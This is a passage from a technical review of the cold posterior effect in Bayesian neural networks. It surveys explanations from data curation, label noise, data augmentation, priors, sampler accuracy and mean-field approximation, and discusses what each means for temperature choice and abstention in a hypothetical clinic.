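Curation can produce the cold posterior effect, but it does not seem to be enough to produce it on the datasets that the curation theory was meant to explain. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) trained networks without data augmentation on two curated datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and found that T = 1 was close to optimal on both. They then simulated curation by training a network on part of the data and using it as the labeller.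 For each remaining image, they drew S labels from the network's predicted probabilities and kept the image only if the labels agreed. Cooling helped when they filtered both the training and test images this way, but not when they filtered only the training images.

### Too much assumed noise

Labels can be cleaner than a model assumes for reasons other than unanimous voting. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) examines the probability a model assigns to a second person labelling the same image differently, which should be almost zero for handwritten digits. The paper uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions and describe how very wide Bayesian networks behave. In one two-class example, the probability that two labels of the same input differ fell from 2% at T = 1 to about 0.4% at T = 0.01.

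They then turned to regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, so sampling error could not explain the results. They generated 100 data points from a known prior and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the model assumed the correct noise level, T = 1 gave the best predictions. When it assumed a standard deviation of 1, predictions were best with cooling (T < 1), and when it assumed 0.01, they were best with warming (T > 1).

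The exact formula also shows that the correction is limited. In this regression model, tempering multiplies the predictive variance by T at every input and leaves the mean prediction unchanged. If assuming too much noise has made the fitted curve too smooth, tempering does not correct this. Because every variance scales by the same factor, a system that defers its 20% most uncertain predictions would defer the same ones at any temperature. In classification, the deferred predictions may change with temperature, and Adlam and colleagues note that changing the temperature there is not equivalent to changing the prior.

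A designer can correct the noise level directly in regression, because the likelihood has a variance that can be set. The usual classification likelihood has no such setting. In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Kapoor and colleagues worked out how much noise it implies. They used the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities whose parameters behave like counts of labels already seen. If every list is equally likely beforehand, each class starts with a count of 1. Observing a label adds 1 to the count of its class. With C classes, the expected probability of the observed class is then

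2 / (C + 1)

With 100 classes, a model trained on an image's label would give that label a probability of only 2/101, or about 2%. Tempering the likelihood to T = 0.01 adds 100 to the label's count instead of 1, which raises the probability to 101/200, or 50.5%. These figures treat each image separately, but in a real network all images share the same weights, so the confidence may be much higher or lower.

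Their alternative to tempering, the noisy Dirichlet model, keeps the label's count at 1 and lowers every class's starting count from 1 to a small number α. The expected probability becomes (1 + α)/(1 + Cα), which is again 50.5% when α = 0.01 and C = 100. Lowering the starting counts amounts to a prior belief that each training image clearly belongs to one class, without specifying which.

Kapoor and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using augmented images. With the usual likelihood, accuracy was highest at T = 0.001. With the noisy Dirichlet model and α = 10⁻⁶, accuracy was roughly constant across temperatures and close to its best at T = 1. When they added label noise, the best values of both T and α changed, so a designer using either method needs to know something about how reliable the labels are.

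### Many versions of the same image

In the experiments where cooling helps most, training usually augments the images with random flips or crops. Kapoor and colleagues showed that if each image has K altered versions, a stochastic-gradient sampler in effect raises the likelihood of each version to the power 1/K, so all K versions together count as one image. If the K versions were independent observations, this weighting would undercount the data by a factor of K, and a temperature of 1/K would correct that.

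The theory predicts that more varied alterations need lower temperatures, and the experiments showed this. T = 1 gave the best negative log-likelihood when the program only flipped the images, which gives two versions of each. Random crops give about 100 versions, and the best temperature for them was between 0.01 and 0.1. AugMix, a scheme with far more variety, needed T = 0.0001 or less.

But altered versions of an image are not independent. If every "alteration" returned the original image, counting it K times would add no information, and cooling to 1/K would be plain overcounting. Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculated the right correction for a simple case. Suppose the task is to estimate a mean from observations with variance σ², and the program makes B copies of each observation by adding fresh noise with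 variance τ². Copies of the same observation share its original error. If the model wrongly treats all the copies as independent, tempering its likelihood gives exactly the right posterior at

T = (τ² + Bσ²) / (τ² + σ²)

With ten copies and both variances equal to 1, T is 11/2, or 5.5, so the ten copies count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. If the added noise is zero, T is 10 and the ten copies count as one.

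These temperatures are above 1 because the calculation counts every copy. Standard software counts only the original observations, and by that count the same posterior has a temperature of 5.5/10, or 0.55. Whether a posterior trained on augmented data is hot or cold depends partly on how the copies are counted, so a temperature below 1 does not by itself prove that anyone has exaggerated the evidence.

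Bachmann and colleagues tested the theory on networks that differed in how much their outputs change when an image is altered. If the outputs hardly change, the altered versions add almost no information, so cooling should be unnecessary. They used group convolutions, layers that make a network largely insensitive to flips and quarter turns. Adding quarter turns to the training images markedly lowered the best temperature for an ordinary ResNet-20 but hardly lowered it for the network with group convolutions. In a version built to be almost completely insensitive, the uncooled posterior did nearly as well as the best one. Cooling helped again when they added 10-degree rotations, to which this network was sensitive.

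Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* that the usual way of training on altered images does not use a valid likelihood. Suppose a network gives two versions of a photograph probabilities of disease of 0.9 and 0.5. The usual method averages the log-likelihoods, which gives "diseased" a value of √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.67, and "healthy" a value of √(0.1 × 0.5), or 0.22. The two add up to 0.89 instead of 1, and the shortfall varies from image to image.

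Their remedy was to average the network's outputs over the versions before comparing the average with the label. In the example this gives 0.7 and 0.3, which is a proper distribution. They tried averaging probabilities and averaging raw scores. For each, they either drew fresh alterations throughout training or fixed eight per image beforehand. With eight fixed alterations they could compute the likelihood exactly. They drew 300 networks from each posterior for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and cooling still improved accuracy and log-likelihood in every variant but one. The exception, which averaged raw scores over eight fixed alterations, had clearly the worst predictions.

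Nabarro and colleagues conclude that the invalid likelihood does not explain the cold posterior effect. They suggest that the absence of the effect on unaltered images is the misleading result. They argue that augmentation improves predictions so much that a model which includes it is probably closer to the truth. If that model needs cooling, something else must be wrong with it, and they suspect data curation or the prior.

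Kapoor and colleagues answer that a valid likelihood can still be wrong, because the people who labeled the training images did not consider all their possible alterations. Bachmann and colleagues object that the averaging model has the process backwards, since programs make the altered images from the originals. Both replies are reasonable. The experiments of Nabarro and colleagues rule out a purely technical fault, in which probabilities fail to add up to one, but not the possibility that training on altered images misstates how much evidence each label provides, as the other two theories propose. A clinic that trained on altered photographs would still have no formula for the right temperature, because the number of independent photographs they are equivalent to depends on the network as well as on the alterations.

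### Priors on predictions

Adjusting the usual Gaussian prior on the weights, with T left at 1, is a poor way to account for labels that are cleaner than the model implies. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, varied the width of this prior for ResNet-20. Networks drawn from a wide prior were very confident before any training, but after training on CIFAR-10, every posterior at T = 1 had low confidence, whatever the width of the prior. Temperature had a much larger effect. A cooled posterior could reach 99% confidence from a prior whose networks were about 10% confident, the minimum with ten classes.

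Marek and colleagues also looked for a prior on the network's predictions, as Kapoor and colleagues had done. They found that the density of the noisy Dirichlet prior grows without limit as class probabilities approach zero, so applying it to network weights gives a posterior that cannot be normalised. Kapoor and colleagues had avoided this problem by using a Gaussian approximation. Marek and colleagues showed that the approximation combines a valid prior with an altered likelihood, and that neither part alone matched the accuracy of a cold posterior. The flat temperature curve on CIFAR-10 is therefore not evidence that a better prior is enough.

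Their own prior, DirClip, limits the growth by treating any log-probability below a chosen value, such as −10, as equal to that value. Strengthening this prior at T = 1 raised training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as good as a cold posterior.

DirClip is hard to sample from. It rewards confidence in any class, so it can push a randomly initialised network that leans towards a wrong class further towards that class. With a strong version of the prior, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. The sampler worked only when it started from a network that already classified every training image correctly. In one slice through the space of weights, the DirClip posterior was densest at a network with 10% training accuracy. This leaves some doubt about whether a perfect sampler would also reach 94%, although the density at a single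 point does not determine how much probability lies around it.

A second proposal, the "confidence prior", comes closer to the cold posterior. It multiplies the ordinary likelihood by the highest class probability raised to the power 1/T − 1. At T = 1/5, a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8⁴ × 0.8 = 0.8⁵, the same as under likelihood tempering. A network that gives 0.8 to the wrong label and 0.2 to the correct one scores 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.08, whereas likelihood tempering gives 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. The two methods agree for networks that fit the training labels, and they converge as T falls.

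No current method can sample properly from the confidence prior, because it creates many local peaks where a sampler gets stuck. Marek and colleagues offer the prior as a justification for cold posteriors, which approximate it and are much easier to sample. It justifies them as an expression of the belief that a good network should be sure of its prediction for each training image.

### Several causes and one symptom

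Since each theory has some experimental support, Noci and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They used the code of Wenzel and colleagues and compared six temperatures between 0.001 and 1. Their main results, all with ResNet-20, were:

| Training and test data | Did cooling help? |
|---|---|
| All of SVHN or CIFAR-10, images unaltered | No |
| Simulated curation of the training images only | No |
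| Simulated curation of training and test images | Yes |
| SVHN or CIFAR-10 with augmentation | Yes |
| Random subsets of SVHN, images unaltered | Yes, and more for smaller subsets |

The subset experiment tested the prior. The likelihood has one factor for each training image, while the prior enters only once, so the prior has more influence when there are fewer images. Taking a random subset does not change how carefully people chose the images, so the curation theory predicts the same best temperature at every size. Instead, the cold posterior effect grew steadily stronger as the subsets shrank from 32,768 images to 4,096. Noci and colleagues take this as strong evidence against the standard Gaussian prior, and conclude that the effect has several causes and no simple remedy.

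Kapoor and colleagues accept that there may be several causes but think they all work by distorting the assumed label noise. They also suggest that very small datasets cause a separate problem, because the posterior then stays too wide in some directions.

Zhang's (2024) thesis, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, identifies underfitting as what these causes have in common. It proves that a wrong likelihood or prior produces the cold posterior effect only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less well than it could. Cooling the likelihood moves probability towards weight settings that explain the training labels better, so the average training loss cannot rise as T falls. If the test loss also falls, the cooled posterior fits both the training and test data better than the ordinary one, which therefore underfits. The regression example is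 consistent with this account, because its model assumed too little noise, followed the data too closely and needed warming.

Zhang also shows that tempered posteriors are ordinary Bayesian posteriors of other models, in which both the likelihood and the prior depend on T. At T = 1/2, for example, the probabilities are squared. If a weight setting gives two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the squares add up to 0.68, and dividing them by 0.68 gives 0.94 and 0.06, a valid likelihood. The leftover factor of 0.68 does not depend on which label is correct, so it can become part of the prior. A setting that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a factor of only 0.5, so the new prior favours weight settings that are sure about the training images.

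This answers the objection that a cold posterior is incoherent, but being the posterior of some model is an easy condition to meet. A designer who picks the temperature T by its test score does not necessarily believe the model that T implies. That model would also give a probability of 0.94 where the original likelihood gives 0.8. Wilson and Izmailov point out that two models can have the same posterior over weights but make different predictions. In practice, researchers usually take the weights from the cold posterior and compute the predictions with the original likelihood.

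### Ambiguous inputs in use

The two predictions lead to different decisions in the clinic. Given that all five doctors agree, the probability of a "diseased" label is 0.328/(0.328 + 0.0003), or 0.999. Aitchison recommends this figure for test images that went through the same filter as the training images. For images taken "from the wild" and labelled by one person, the right figure is 0.8. If a referral is counted as one-tenth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, the program should diagnose the filtered photograph and send the unfiltered one to a doctor.

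Computing predictions with the original likelihood avoids this mistake, but the cold posterior over weights still reflects only photographs whose labels people agreed on. The rejected photographs would have trained the network to be uncertain about images like them. Discussing their noisy Dirichlet prior, Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that low noise is a reasonable belief about the training images, but that nobody should expect a network to classify every possible input with high confidence.

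In one simulation, Aitchison trained a model on curated points and tested it on all points, including those the labellers disagreed on, and the best temperature stayed around 1. In another, Noci and colleagues found no benefit from cooling when they left the test images unfiltered. The Galaxy Zoo results are less clear, because cooling gave a small improvement even on randomly chosen galaxies, but the training images there were also unfiltered.

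None of these experiments measured abstention, so any implications for it are inferred. If cooling helps because benchmark images are unambiguous, the extra confidence is justified for unambiguous images, but not necessarily for the blurred or borderline photographs that a clinic receives every day and most needs to refer. A clinic that chose its temperature using photographs its graders agreed about could end up with a program whose predictions are overconfident on the rest. The clinic could check for this by keeping the disputed photographs in its test set.

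## The view that an accurately computed posterior needs no cooling

Explanations based on flaws in the likelihood or the prior assume that the ordinary posterior predicts badly. Yao had instead suspected that the sampler was the problem. Izmailov and colleagues tested this in 2021 by using an enormous amount of computation to approximate the posterior at T = 1, and found little evidence that it needs cooling. If they are right, a designer could leave the temperature at 1 and interpret disagreement between weight settings in the usual way.

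### Sixty million passes through the data

They used the same networks as Wenzel and colleagues, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the CNN-LSTM on IMDB film reviews. They did not augment the images, and they replaced batch normalisation with a layer that processes each image separately, so the likelihood was valid.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives its particle a random push and then follows its path in small steps. Each step requires the slope of the posterior, computed from all the training data. If the path is too short, the next sample is nearly a copy of the last. Izmailov and colleagues set the path length to π/2 times the standard deviation of the prior, because on a round Gaussian the endpoint of such a path does not depend on its starting point. For CIFAR-10 the prior variance was 1/5, so the path length was 0.702, and with a step size of 0.00001 each sample took 70,248 steps.

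They ran three chains, which are independent runs from different starting points. From each they discarded the first 50 samples and kept the next 240. Each sample required 70,248 passes through the training data, so all 3 × 290 samples required about 61 million, compared with 500 for the conventionally trained network in the same paper. One sample took roughly an hour on 512 chips.

In a smaller test with the accept-or-reject step switched off, the negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 was 0.33 at the small step size and 0.90 at a step size 50 times larger. Numerical error alone can therefore make the T = 1 posterior look far worse than it is.

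### Do the chains agree?

No finite run can prove that a sampler has covered the whole posterior. The usual check, R-hat, compares the variance of a quantity across all chains with its average variance within a single chain. A value near 1 means that the quantity varies about as much within one chain as across all of them together, while a large value means that the chains are stuck in different places.

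Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for every weight and every predicted test probability. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was also below 1.1 for most weights, but very large for some, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions over the weights.

Failing the check in the weights need not matter, because many different weight settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights without changing any prediction. A clinic uses the predictions, and their results on the check are good, though not perfect: 9% of the probabilities failed on CIFAR-10. Because a system abstains on its doubtful cases, these failures would matter if they were mostly on doubtful images.

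Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue for much wider use of sampling but call the standard convergence checks problematic for neural networks. They consider checks on weights uninformative and say checks on predictions can favor misleading uniformity. Izmailov and colleagues concede that most of the posterior could in theory lie in regions that no chain reached. Their samples are still the best available approximation of these posteriors.

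### Predictions at T = 1

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB, the ordinary posterior, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, had better accuracy and log-likelihood than a single network, a deep ensemble of 50 networks and mean-field variational inference. Calibration error was about the same for all methods except the single network, which had the highest error. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was roughly 89.6% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 88.5% for the ensemble and 83.4% for the single network.

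This result reverses the finding of Wenzel and colleagues, whose T = 1 average was four percentage points less accurate than a single network. But their single network reached 92.2%, partly because it trained on augmented images. Izmailov and colleagues also used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Their posterior, the most carefully computed in the literature, is still less accurate on CIFAR-10 than one conventional network trained with augmentation. They established that averaging at T = 1 helps when no method uses augmentation.

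Their posterior was also somewhat underconfident, meaning that its predictions were correct more often than its probabilities implied. A system that applied Chow's rule to these probabilities would defer some cases it could have answered safely. In most medical settings this is less harmful than overconfidence, though it takes up doctors' time.

They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to compare temperatures only on the film reviews, running one chain at each of six temperatures between 0.03 and 10 and keeping 40 samples from each. A temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, while calibration error was slightly lower at colder temperatures. Wenzel and colleagues had found that the best temperature for the same network was between about 0.01 and 0.2.

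Izmailov and colleagues also chose their prior variance on validation data, and it was far below the value of 1 that Wenzel and colleagues used. Cooling tightens the effective prior, so a narrower prior could have had part of the same effect. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because in shorter runs Izmailov and colleagues beat ordinary training with every prior width they tried.

They did no such temperature comparison for CIFAR-10 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For images, the case against cooling depends on a different experiment.

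### Switching off augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues took the published code of Wenzel and colleagues, including its stochastic-gradient sampler, and ran ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation. They did this both with batch normalisation and with the replacement layer:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy at T = 1 | Cross-entropy at T = 0.1 |
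|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Replacement | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Replacement | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Cooling improves both measures with augmentation but worsens both without it, whichever normalisation the unaugmented network uses. Because the sampler and code are the same throughout, this is strong evidence that augmentation causes the benefit of cooling in this set-up, although it rests on one chain per setting and only two temperatures. The harm from cooling unaugmented networks is less certain than the benefit for augmented ones, because cooling to T = 0.019 slightly improved accuracy in the corresponding experiment by Wenzel and colleagues.

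Augmentation cannot explain the result on the IMDB film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues did not augment the text. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that the sampler's bias spreads the samples too widely and that cooling compensates for this. When they ran the published code on IMDB with its default settings, accuracy at T = 1 was 85.5%, compared with 81% in the original paper.

*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) supports them with an independent experiment on the same text network. It compared temperatures for several approximations, using five random seeds for each. The Laplace approximation and variational inference predicted much better below T = 1, while stochastic-gradient sampling showed only a very mild cold posterior effect. With many parallel chains, cooling the sampler to T = 0, which turns it into an ordinary deep ensemble, made predictions worse. The paper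 attributes the cold posterior effect mainly to crude approximations.

Izmailov and colleagues call the cold posterior effect "largely an artifact of data augmentation", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Noci and colleagues found the effect on small subsets of SVHN without augmentation, although they used the stochastic-gradient sampler whose accuracy is in question here. Nabarro and colleagues still found it after using a likelihood that validly accounts for augmentation. Marek and colleagues review this work and conclude that the effect has several possible causes.

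The most accurate of the table's eight settings, at 91.1%, uses both augmentation and cooling. This is a practical problem for the view that cooling is unnecessary. Giving up augmentation to avoid cooling would lower accuracy to 86.9%. Few designers of image classifiers would accept that loss, and most image classifiers train on augmented images.

### When temperature stops mattering

A theorem by McLatchie and colleagues on tempered likelihoods supports a related conclusion without any sampling. As the number of observations grows, the predictive distribution approaches that of the single best-fitting parameter value across any fixed range of temperatures that excludes zero and infinity. If all temperatures lead to the same predictions, cooling cannot improve them.

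The earlier example, estimating the mean of a Gaussian with a flat prior, shows how quickly this happens. After n observations with average m, the prediction is centred on m and has variance 1 + T/n. The expected excess loss, which is the average amount by which its negative log-likelihood exceeds that of the true distribution, is

½ ln(1 + T/n) + (1 + 1/n) / (2(1 + T/n)) − ½

The first term grows with T because a wider prediction gives less probability to typical observations. The second shrinks because a wider prediction is penalised less when m is off target. The two effects balance exactly at T = 1, whatever the value of n:

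| Observations | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0495 | 0.0477 | 0.1216 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 | 0.00052 |

With ten observations, T = 10 is clearly too warm and T = 0.1 is slightly too cold. With 1,000 observations, the ordinary posterior (T = 1) is still the best choice on average, but the gap between it and T = 0.1 is about 0.0000002, which is too small to detect from test scores.

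Temperature can matter when samples are small. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have a disease and the first five patients are all healthy, which happens about a third of the time. A posterior cooled to T = 0 would put the share of sick patients at zero and so rule out the disease in every later patient. Any posterior with some spread would avoid this. McLatchie and colleagues use a similar example to warn against taking their theorem as a reason to ignore parameter uncertainty. In another of their examples, the prior is centred on the true value, and warm posteriors do best at first because they give the data less weight.

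The theorem does not require a correct model, but it does require that parameter values close to the best one give similar predictions and that the posterior concentrate around that value as data accumulate. Neural networks never meet these conditions, though McLatchie and colleagues suggest that weaker conditions might be enough.

The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples give some idea of how far these networks are from the second condition. For most weights, the posterior was about as wide as the prior, so the data had barely narrowed them down. The sampled networks also disagreed in their predictions. On some CIFAR-10 test images, the probability of the correct class was close to 1 for some networks and close to 0 for others, so the posterior had not settled on one function. This disagreement can't be explained by changes that leave predictions the same, such as swapping hidden units. Accuracy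 also differed by several percentage points between temperatures, where the theorem would predict almost no difference.

The theorem therefore gives weak support for leaving a neural network at T = 1. Even where it applies, it implies that cooling does not harm predictions. For abstention, it mostly describes the easy case, where there is so much data that averaging over the posterior hardly changes any decision to answer or defer.

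### The posteriors people can afford

Izmailov and colleagues used their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples as the reference for judging more affordable methods on the CIFAR-10 test images. The last column gives the average share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two sets of predictions equal:

| Method | Accuracy | Same top class as the reference | Probability to be moved |
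|---|---|---|---|
| One Hamiltonian chain, against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.07 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.10 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.12 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.14 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.19 |

The best stochastic-gradient sampler is as accurate as the reference but not interchangeable with it. A 0.1 shift in confidence is enough to move a case from 0.85 to 0.95, across a referral threshold of 0.9. Even separate chains of the reference method choose different classes for 6% of the images, so part of the gap between the sampler and the reference reflects the limits of the reference.

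Sampling has become much faster since 2021. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling now takes about as long as the ordinary training that finds its starting point, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times longer. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) applied a new small-batch sampler to ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights. On CIFAR-10, the sampler reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a deep ensemble, and had a better log-likelihood. *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024) found better calibration than with standard training on three image datasets, one of them chest X-rays.

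These samplers are still approximate. The one from Paulin and colleagues explores the neighbourhood of individual solutions rather than the whole posterior. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is still biased, and they measured the bias on simple ten-dimensional distributions where the right answer is known. On a stretched Gaussian with correlated noise, its squared error was 0.055, compared with 0.235 for an older small-batch sampler and 0.0001 for a version that used exact gradients.

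Most of the computation now goes into making predictions. Each new case has to be run through every stored sample, and Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as running a single network. A clinic might accept that for a small network and a few hundred photographs a day, but it would rule out the method for a very large model.

Sommer and Rügamer also observe that practitioners with large networks often use the crudest approximations, such as mean-field variational inference. The case against cooling is weakest for these methods. In the software-library experiment, both variational inference and the Laplace approximation showed a strong cold posterior effect, and Odgers and colleagues show that a suitably cooled mean-field approximation can match the exact posterior's predictions in a simple Gaussian model. Cooling would then correct the approximation,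 and a low temperature would not mean that the designer had overstated the evidence.

The view is well supported only for systems with a valid likelihood, unaugmented data and a good sampler, and only on test cases that resemble the training data. On corrupted images, the same Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks did surprisingly badly. A designer whose system meets these conditions has good reason to start at T = 1 and to treat a large gain from cooling as a sign of a problem with the sampler or the training data. A clinic that fits a Laplace approximation to a network trained on augmented retina photographs does not meet them. Setting T = 1 would not give the clinic the posterior that Izmailov and colleagues studied, or ensure that disagreement between its sampled networks reflects the uncertainty left by the data.

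## Whether a temperature chosen on familiar data suits unfamiliar data

A designer whose approximate posterior is too wide can lower its temperature until its predictions match those of the exact posterior. Odgers and colleagues worked out when this succeeds for mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. In the regression models they solved exactly, a temperature below 1 corrects the predictions on inputs like the training data, but inputs unlike the training data need a higher temperature, often above 1. This complicates abstention because designers choose the temperature on familiar data but need the uncertainty most on unfamiliar cases.

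### Two measurements that always move together

Odgers and colleagues studied Bayesian linear regression with the correct prior and noise level, so neither a wrong model nor data augmentation can explain their results. Suppose a clinic predicts a severity score as a weighted sum of two blood measurements, each recorded as a deviation from the average. The prior gives each weight a variance of 1, and the noise in the scores also has a variance of 1. In all 99 training patients, both measurements were 0.71 units from the average in the same direction.

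For a new patient like these, the exact posterior variance of the prediction, excluding noise, is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. For a patient with one measurement 0.71 units above average and the other 0.71 below, the variance stays at its prior value of 1, because the training data contain no information about such a patient.

The exact posterior separates the two patients through a correlation. The training data pin down the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so if one weight is high the other must be low. A mean-field approximation cannot represent this. Odgers and colleagues show that the variance it gives each weight is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances, which is the reciprocal of their average reciprocal. Here both variances count equally:

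1 / (½ × 1/0.01 + ½ × 1/1) = 1/50.5 ≈ 0.0198

A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest input. Both weights have a variance of 0.0198 and the approximation treats them as independent, so the prediction has the same variance for both patients. That is twice the correct value for the familiar patient and about a fiftieth of the correct value for the unfamiliar one.

In this model, cooling to temperature T multiplies the mean-field variances by T and leaves the mean prediction unchanged. (Tempering the likelihood alone would shift the mean as well.) Setting T = 0.505 lowers both patients' variances to 0.01, which is correct for the familiar patient but 100 times too small for the unfamiliar one. Setting T = 50.5 would correct the unfamiliar patient's variance but make the familiar patient's 100 times too large.

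If the clinic refers anyone whose variance exceeds 0.015, it refers only the unfamiliar patient when it uses the exact posterior. With the mean-field approximation, it refers both patients at T = 1 and neither at T = 0.505. No temperature gives the right decision for both patients under this approximation, because their variances are equal at every T. In larger regression models the variances differ between inputs, but T never changes their order, as in the exact regression that Adlam and colleagues analysed.

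The overestimate and the underestimate always come together, because the ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the principal directions of the exact posterior average exactly 1. In the example, the ratios are 1.98 and 0.02. If the prior is equally wide in every direction, the mean-field variance is never too small in the direction in which the training inputs vary most, and its average over the training inputs is never below the exact average.

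Adding weights makes the problem worse. Suppose a model has 1,024 weights but the training inputs still lie along one diagonal line, and the exact variances are again 0.01 along the line and 1 at right angles to it:

| | 2 weights | 1,024 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact variance, familiar input | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Exact variance, unfamiliar input | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-field variance, either input | 0.0198 | 0.91 |
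| T that corrects the familiar input | 0.505 | 0.011 |
| T that corrects the unfamiliar input | 50.5 | 1.1 |

With 1,024 weights, the data have almost no effect on how certain the mean-field approximation is. Odgers and colleagues simulated models of this size and a smaller size 10,000 times and scored their predictions by negative log-likelihood. On familiar inputs, the larger model at T = 1 did far worse than the MAP estimate, which has no posterior spread, and cooling too far did much less damage than cooling too little. Tuning T on familiar data therefore penalizes an overly cold posterior only slightly, even though such a posterior has almost no uncertainty left for unfamiliar inputs. On inputs at right angles to the training data, warming improved the smaller model, and the best temperature for the larger one was about 1.

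### Real data and neural networks

The same pattern appeared on regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning data. Odgers and colleagues predicted with a weighted sum of 500 fixed bump-shaped functions, which still allows an exact posterior. They sorted each dataset by one feature, held out part of the range as the unfamiliar test set, and divided the rest at random into training data and a familiar test set. They did this 15 times per dataset, each time trying 100 temperatures and recording which one brought the mean-field predictions closest to those of the exact posterior, using several measures of distance.

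On the training data and the familiar test sets, the best temperature was below 1 for every dataset and measure. On the unfamiliar sets, it was always higher than on the familiar ones and often above 1, although the exact value depended on the measure and the choice of held-out points.

These experiments compare the approximation with the exact posterior, not with true outcomes. They show that one temperature cannot correct the approximation everywhere, but they do not show whether the exact posterior is right about unfamiliar patients, which a clinic would also want to know. Unfamiliar inputs also do not always require a higher temperature, since lowering it can improve accuracy on noisy images.

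There is little evidence on this question for neural networks. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on points from a sine curve, one with layers of 16 units and the other with layers of 512. Both fitted the curve reasonably well, but the larger one was much less certain where it had data. This agrees with the theory, but they did not vary the temperature or compare either network with an exact posterior. They also cite two earlier papers. One found that mean-field networks are too certain on some unfamiliar inputs, and the other found that some very wide mean-field networks return to the prior even on familiar inputs. The regression result could plausibly carry over to neural networks, because training data usually constrain a large network's weights in only a few directions. Nobody has yet shown how much the best temperatures for familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ in a large image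 classifier.

### Choosing T from validation data

A better approximation would remove the mean-field error, but the designer would still have to choose T. Familiar data are a poor guide to that choice even when the posterior is exact. In the blood-test example, the exact posterior at temperature T gives a new score a total variance of 1 + 0.01T for the familiar patient and 1 + T for the unfamiliar one. Cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.01 lowers the familiar patient's variance from 1.01 to 1.0001 and the unfamiliar patient's from 2 to 1.01. Averaged over the prior, the negative log-likelihood rises by about 0.00002 for familiar patients and 0.15 for unfamiliar ones. The rise for familiar patients is too small to detect, so a clinic that chose T using their data could easily end up with the colder posterior by chance.

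Researchers normally choose the temperature T by validation on familiar data. Adlam and colleagues point out that, in Gaussian process regression, tuning T on a validation set is directly analogous to empirical Bayes, which fits the prior to the data. But such tuning can fit only the aspects of the prior that the data reveal.

The standard way to choose a temperature is a grid search, which samples the posterior again at every candidate temperature and keeps the one with the best validation score. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* instead fits the temperature T first, then samples the posterior once at that temperature. To fit T, it raises each predicted probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to one, and trains the weights and T together to fit the labels until the fit to a validation set stops improving. The paper found that fitting T together with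 the weights, rather than after training as in output temperature scaling, was essential for a good posterior temperature.

The shortcut for choosing T performed about as well as a grid search over nine temperatures and was four to eight times faster. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, accuracy was 88.4% at T = 1 and 92.8% with either method. Without augmentation, both methods raised accuracy from 89.1% to 89.9%, which is a mild cold posterior effect in a setting where Izmailov and colleagues had reported none. The supporting theory covers only a bound for linear regression, and there is no formal guarantee for neural networks in general.

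The best temperature also depends on what the designer measures. In the grid search, log-likelihood and accuracy could be highest at different values of T. The paper also summarises a large 2022 experiment by Fortuin and colleagues, which compared several priors on four measures. With heavy-tailed priors, T = 1 was best for accuracy and log-likelihood, while warmer posteriors tended to have lower calibration error. The best temperature for detecting unfamiliar inputs showed no general trend. A clinic that tunes T for accuracy therefore has no reason to expect the same value to help it detect photographs from a faulty camera.

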